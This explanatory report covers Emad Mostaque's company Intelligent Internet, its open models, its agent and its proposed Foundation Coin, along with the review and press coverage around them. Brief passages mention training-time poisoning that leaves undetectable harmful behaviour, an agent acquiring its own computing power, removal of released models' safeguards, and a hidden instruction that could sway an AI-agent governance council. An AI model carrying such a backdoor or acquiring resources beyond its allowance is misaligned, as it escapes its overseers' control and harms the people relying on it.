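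II-Agent's GitHub stars show that people noticed it but don't measure how many use it, and people who use only the hosted version may never visit GitHub. The company says thousands used the test version, but it has not published figures that anyone could check. A better sign of outside interest in the medical model is that another group, DevQuasar, converted one of the company's models into a smaller format for home computers.

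### The currency in the white paper

In his July 2025 white paper, Mostaque names the planned currency Foundation Coin. Only useful AI work could create coins, a rule he calls Proof-of-Benefit. Four kinds of work would count at launch: answering people's requests, training models, cleaning data and coordinating agents.

The organisations running the network, called validators, would do the work. A validator would issue a receipt with a digital fingerprint of the work's inputs and outputs, along with a quality score. If the score was high enough and validators holding two-thirds of the deposited coins signed the receipt, the network would add a block to its ledger and create new coins, 50 per block at first. Any validator could challenge a receipt. The validator that issued it would then have to reveal the work, and monitoring software would check it again. If fraud was proven, that validator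 would lose part of its deposit.

Mostaque wants to launch with twelve validators, called National Champions, and eventually have at least one for every country. Each would run large computing centres and give the people in its territory a free daily allowance of AI. Each would also issue a local currency, partly backed by Foundation Coins.

The quality score is the hardest part to get right. Bitcoin's computers can check instantly whether a miner has solved a numerical puzzle, but no such test shows whether an AI's answer helped a patient or a pupil. A validator might also send itself requests and earn coins for answering them. Rerunning the work would confirm that the validator had done the computing, but not that anyone needed it. Mostaque would set the pass marks at launch and later hand control of them to a council of fifteen AI agents, with people signing the final decisions.

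The white paper's estimate that nearly all coins will exist after twelve years relies on the reward halving twice as fast as Bitcoin's. But the stated halving interval is the same as Bitcoin's, 210,000 blocks, so the estimate works only if new blocks arrive just over four minutes apart, instead of Bitcoin's ten. The inconsistency is easy to fix, but it suggests that the design was still a draft.

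### What had arrived by 2026

The white paper's first phase was to publish the code and launch a test network. In April 2026, nine months after the white paper appeared, Own Your Mind found no test network, blockchain code, coin or validators, and no one named as a future National Champion. The company's blog had announced none of these by 19 May. No launch has come to light since, but those are the latest direct checks.

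Nobody can buy an official Foundation Coin yet. Own Your Mind found an unofficial token called "II" listed on the trading platform CoinSwitch and warned readers not to buy it.

SAGE, short for Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is in a similar position. Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Beta Now Open* promised more information about SAGE and an open-source release of the updated II-Agent. The company later said it had released the II-Agent code, but SAGE had not shipped by 27 April 2026, and the blog carried no launch announcement three weeks later. Until the company publishes a working version or a technical description, outsiders cannot tell what SAGE would do for a government or how much of it exists.

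## How supporters, critics, press and investors judge Intelligent Internet

Most public praise for Intelligent Internet comes from podcast hosts and newsletter writers who have interviewed Mostaque or recommended his plans. The most detailed criticism comes from a reviewer who likes the company's software and shares many of its aims. Few people on either side have published tests of the software.

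### The argument for open AI

When Mostaque left Stability AI, he argued that nobody could beat centralised AI with more centralised AI. A new company might have better intentions than OpenAI or Google, but its users would still depend on its owners if it kept its models private. On The Cognitive Revolution, he asked who would own the AI that becomes a child's best friend, and whether anyone outside could see how it was built. He also thinks the leading labs' ties with the defence industry will push them towards models built for command and control.

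Mostaque puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at about 50%, but thinks the danger would be even greater without AI. His case for openness is therefore about what kind of AI to build, a question he doubts regulation or a pause will settle.

Supporters' best evidence is Stable Diffusion. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said its release did more than anything except ChatGPT to start the current AI boom. Anyone who had downloaded the model could also keep using it while Stability AI ran short of money and changed its leaders. Intelligent Internet's free licences protect users in the same way, so someone who runs its tools at home has less need to trust Mostaque than a customer of a hosted service would.

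The argument is weaker on where the models come from, because Intelligent Internet builds its tools on models from large, centralised companies. Own Your Mind warns that a change in the licence or availability of Alibaba's Qwen3 would affect Intelligent Internet's work. Alibaba cannot take back the copies people already have, but it could stop releasing new models. For now, Intelligent Internet gives people more control over how they use other companies' AI but does not replace those companies.

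### Models that nobody can recall

Releasing a model gives users control over their copies, which is both the main advantage of release and the main objection to it. A company that hosts a model can block an abusive user, correct a fault or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this with copies on other people's computers. Users can also often remove a released model's safeguards by training it further.

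Defenders of open models reply that people misuse closed models too, that outsiders can study open ones for faults, and that a company or government can abuse the power to withdraw a model. They also argue that critics should count only the danger a release adds to what is already available. By that measure, Intelligent Internet's models seem to add little danger, because anyone could already download the Qwen3 models they are built on. An ordinary medical mistake is a more likely harm than misuse. If the company found a dangerous error in II-Medical, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

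Mostaque accepts part of the objection. He told Labenz that he worried less about large labs losing control of a model than about decentralised AI, which "can actually go very quickly". He mentioned an agent that could already obtain its own computing power. He proposes building secure, open infrastructure for AI agents. But he treated biological weapons, which are among the misuses that most worry critics of open release, as a separate problem.

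He also warned that someone could "poison" a model in training, giving it harmful behaviour that nobody could detect or train away, and included Qwen among his examples. No evidence has emerged that anyone poisoned Qwen3, but by his own argument a user of II-Medical cannot rule it out.

### The supporters and their interests

Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, gave Mostaque's master plan a prominent launch in July 2025, when he and his co-hosts Dave Blundin and Salim Ismail had Mostaque present it on their podcast, Moonshots. *Moonshots EP 184* (2025), a written summary of the episode, gives his argument that when interest rates fall, companies will hire AI agents instead of people, so central banks will lose their usual way of supporting employment. All the proceeds from selling Foundation Coins would pay for computing devoted to cancer,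 autism, longevity and other problems. It is unclear how this fits with the white paper, in which the network's operators earn the new coins and a treasury takes a share that Mostaque has not yet set.

Diamandis also announced SAGE with Mostaque, so an appearance on Diamandis's show is not an independent check. He co-founded two investment firms, BOLD Capital Partners and Link-Exponential Ventures, according to the Foresight Institute profile *Peter Diamandis*. Blundin and Ismail also work in venture capital, according to the notes to a later episode of Moonshots. Mostaque returned as a guest on that episode, which linked to his papers. There is no public record of any of the hosts' funds investing in Intelligent Internet.

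Labenz disclosed that he intended to buy a few of the company's tokens because he wanted the project to succeed, not because he hoped to profit. He said he had never been much interested in cryptocurrency.

Some newsletter writers described the company's work less carefully. In May 2025, *II-Agent - The first open source agent that is SOTA!*, an article in the newsletter Superintelligence, called the agent "completely transparent and auditable", but also noted that it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model whose workings outsiders cannot audit. The article reported no test of its own.

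Two months later, Rogers wrote in *Why Sovereign AI Feels Like Rooftop Solar* that "open, auditable AI stacks just shipped". Rogers compared paying for a closed model to paying an electricity bill that the customer cannot check, and sovereign AI to owning the solar panels, with the blockchain ledger as the smart meter. But that ledger existed only in the white paper. Rogers also advised businesses to replace a closed model in one of their workflows with II-Agent. If II-Agent called Claude or GPT-5, the business would still be paying for a closed model. It would have to connect II-Agent to a model running on its own machines to get the independence Rogers described. Rogers sells a briefing service and signed the article "Proof-of-Benefit Pathfinder", so it is best read as advocacy.

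### The Own Your Mind review

Own Your Mind's review, last updated in April 2026, gives Intelligent Internet 42 out of 100 for freedom and 23 out of 100 for financial returns. The freedom score measures how much control users have compared with the company:

| Category | Points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 5 of 20 | Models run on users' machines, but there is no network |
| Governance | 2 of 20 | Mostaque makes all the decisions |
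| Coin distribution | 7 of 15 | The plan sets aside no coins for insiders in advance |
| Resistance to censorship | 8 of 15 | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model |
| Control of data | 7 of 15 | Local models keep data private, but hosted tools may not |
| Openness | 13 of 15 | Code, models and datasets are public |

A score of 42 earns a D, which Own Your Mind's *Freedom Score Methodology* defines as "largely centralised with decentralisation narrative". No project the site has reviewed has earned an A.

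Even this score may be too high. Under the site's rules, a project needs a transparent treasury and operations that anyone can verify on a blockchain to earn 13 points for openness. Intelligent Internet has no blockchain and has not disclosed its finances. It fits better in the band for mostly open projects with "some opaque elements", worth seven to nine points. That would lower the total to 36–38 and the grade to an F. The reviewer also calls the models fully reproducible, but nobody can fully reproduce them without Alibaba's data.

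The returns score is of little use for judging an investment anyone could make today, because all 23 points are for the planned coin's design, including ten for its fixed supply. The company gets no points for revenue or for how easily people could buy and sell the coin.

These two low scores put the project in the "Avoid" category, although the written verdict is "Watch closely". The reviewer ran II-Medical, judged it and II-Agent useful, and called the white paper the most ambitious design document in decentralised AI. "Avoid" therefore makes more sense as advice about the future coin than about the software. The reviewer wants to see a public test network, a funded plan with dates, and the names of the first twelve National Champions before raising the freedom score.

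The review is unreliable on some points. It gives $153 million as Stability AI's projected loss for 2023, but that was the projected cost. It also says that Stability AI "imploded", although the company was still trading and growing.

Own Your Mind's creator writes under the pseudonym Bobski (@0xBobski). The site's *About* page states that it has no sponsors and describes decentralised infrastructure as the future of AI. Bobski runs nodes and stakes tokens (locks up coins to support a network). Bobski may therefore have money in rival projects, but isn't hostile to Mostaque's goal.

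### One director and decentralised governance

The review's main criticism is that the company promises decentralised governance but has a single director. L42 Ltd does have only one director, according to CorpSignals, which draws on the official register and also lists one main owner with at least 75% of the company. CorpSignals names neither, but Mostaque is the director and probably the owner too. Others could hold up to a quarter between them. If votes match shares, an owner with 75% can change a British company's constitution without anyone else's agreement.

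This is a normal way to run a young private company, and British law requires only one director. It also does not break the promise in the white paper, which describes a gradual handover after the network launches. At first, the founding National Champions would jointly control the treasury. Later, the council of AI agents would vote on changes to the network's rules. Each change would need a seven-day simulation, two-thirds approval and a 30-day wait. An assembly including experts and jurors chosen by lot would also have a role.

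Even if Mostaque builds all of this, power could stay concentrated. Every council seat would run a version of II-Agent, so a fault or hidden instruction in that software might affect all fifteen votes. People who had deposited more coins would get more votes in elections. The company has not explained how it would choose the first Champions, who would hold power before the council existed.

The charge fairly describes the company today, but it is too early to say that Mostaque has broken his word. The free licence lets users leave and develop their own copy of the code, but it gives them no vote on what Intelligent Internet does. Mostaque could start sharing control without waiting for a blockchain, for example by appointing independent directors.

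### Staff, money and investors

L42's accounts to 30 April 2025 show a small company. CorpSignals lists 15 employees and £263,331 in current assets, meaning cash and other items the company expects to turn into cash within a year. L42 counted as a micro company, which requires meeting two of three conditions: turnover below £632,000, a balance sheet below £316,000 and fewer than ten employees. Since it had 15 employees, it must have met the first two. These figures would not include any money or staff in a separate company.

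L42 probably could not have lasted long on its reserves. If each employee cost £40,000 a year, for example, the annual wage bill would be £600,000, more than twice its current assets. Either revenue came close to the £632,000 limit or someone was putting money in. Own Your Mind suggests Mostaque may be paying for the work himself. The review also lists him as an investor in Prime Intellect, another decentralised-AI company, in March 2025.

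No outside investor in Intelligent Internet is publicly known, but that doesn't show that investors rejected it. Mostaque said in December 2024 that he had not yet held a proper funding round, and no investor has publicly said it turned him down. He also planned to raise money through a cryptocurrency, which could reduce his need for venture capital. The company could also have undisclosed investors, since a private company can take investment without announcing it and an investor with a small stake would not appear among L42's main owners.

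L42 filed a five-page confirmation statement, the yearly check on a company's details, on 12 April 2026. Companies House labelled it "with updates", which can mean a change in shareholders or share capital, among other things, so it is a good place to start looking for a new investor. The company's next accounts, for the year to April 2026, are due by the end of January 2027.

### Press coverage since 2024

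Most coverage of Mostaque since he left Stability AI has been interviews, many of them about the economy. Uzwyshyn's *The Last Economist* explains the argument of Mostaque's 2025 book, *The Last Economy*, that intelligence is becoming the fourth and final factor of production, after land, labour and capital. In September 2025, Labenz interviewed Mostaque again for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, about the book and his plan to fund collectively owned AI with a cryptocurrency.

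Hosts often treat Stable Diffusion as proof of Mostaque's authority. In The Singju Post's transcript *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), Tom Bilyeu introduces him on the podcast Impact Theory as someone with "the credibility to back up the claim" that AI would make the structure of the economy obsolete within 1,000 days, or by June 2028. Releasing an image model is little evidence of skill at predicting unemployment or designing a currency.

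Introductions to the interviews also tend to soften his departure from Stability AI. The description of a May podcast, *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), says he quit "because he saw what was coming", but leaves out the company's cash shortage and his conflict with investors. Labenz did mention Stability AI's "famously bumpy road", but put it down to the difficulty of turning an open research lab into a profitable business.

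There is little independent reporting on Intelligent Internet. Bobski's Own Your Mind review lists 21 sources, and the four news articles among them are all about Stability AI. Its information about Intelligent Internet comes mostly from the company's documents, its code and model pages, business databases and podcasts. There is no known investigation of the new company on the scale of Forbes's work on Stability AI. That may be because Intelligent Internet is much smaller and has not publicly raised money, so it has had fewer investors, customers and former employees for reporters to interview.

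### What developers and researchers think

Developers have shown some interest in the tools, but few have published reviews. Li's mixed experience with II-Agent and Bobski's trial of II-Medical are the main hands-on accounts by outsiders. No named AI researcher appears to have published an assessment of either tool or of the currency's design.

There is also little forum discussion. Indexator, a site that tracks AI companies, records a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News about Zenith, another Intelligent Internet tool. According to its title, Zenith can help ordinary models beat Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models. The post is labelled "Show HN", which the forum reserves for people presenting their own work, so it is publicity and doesn't show what other programmers think.

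The lack of comment seems to reflect inattention more than disapproval. Own Your Mind counted 884 members in the company's group on Discord, a chat service, and 20,400 followers on X, compared with about 290,000 for Mostaque himself. Indexator estimates that people search for "intelligent internet" about 490 times a month and for "emad mostaque book" about 370 times. Many people who follow Mostaque may therefore know his predictions without having tried, or even heard of, his company's software.
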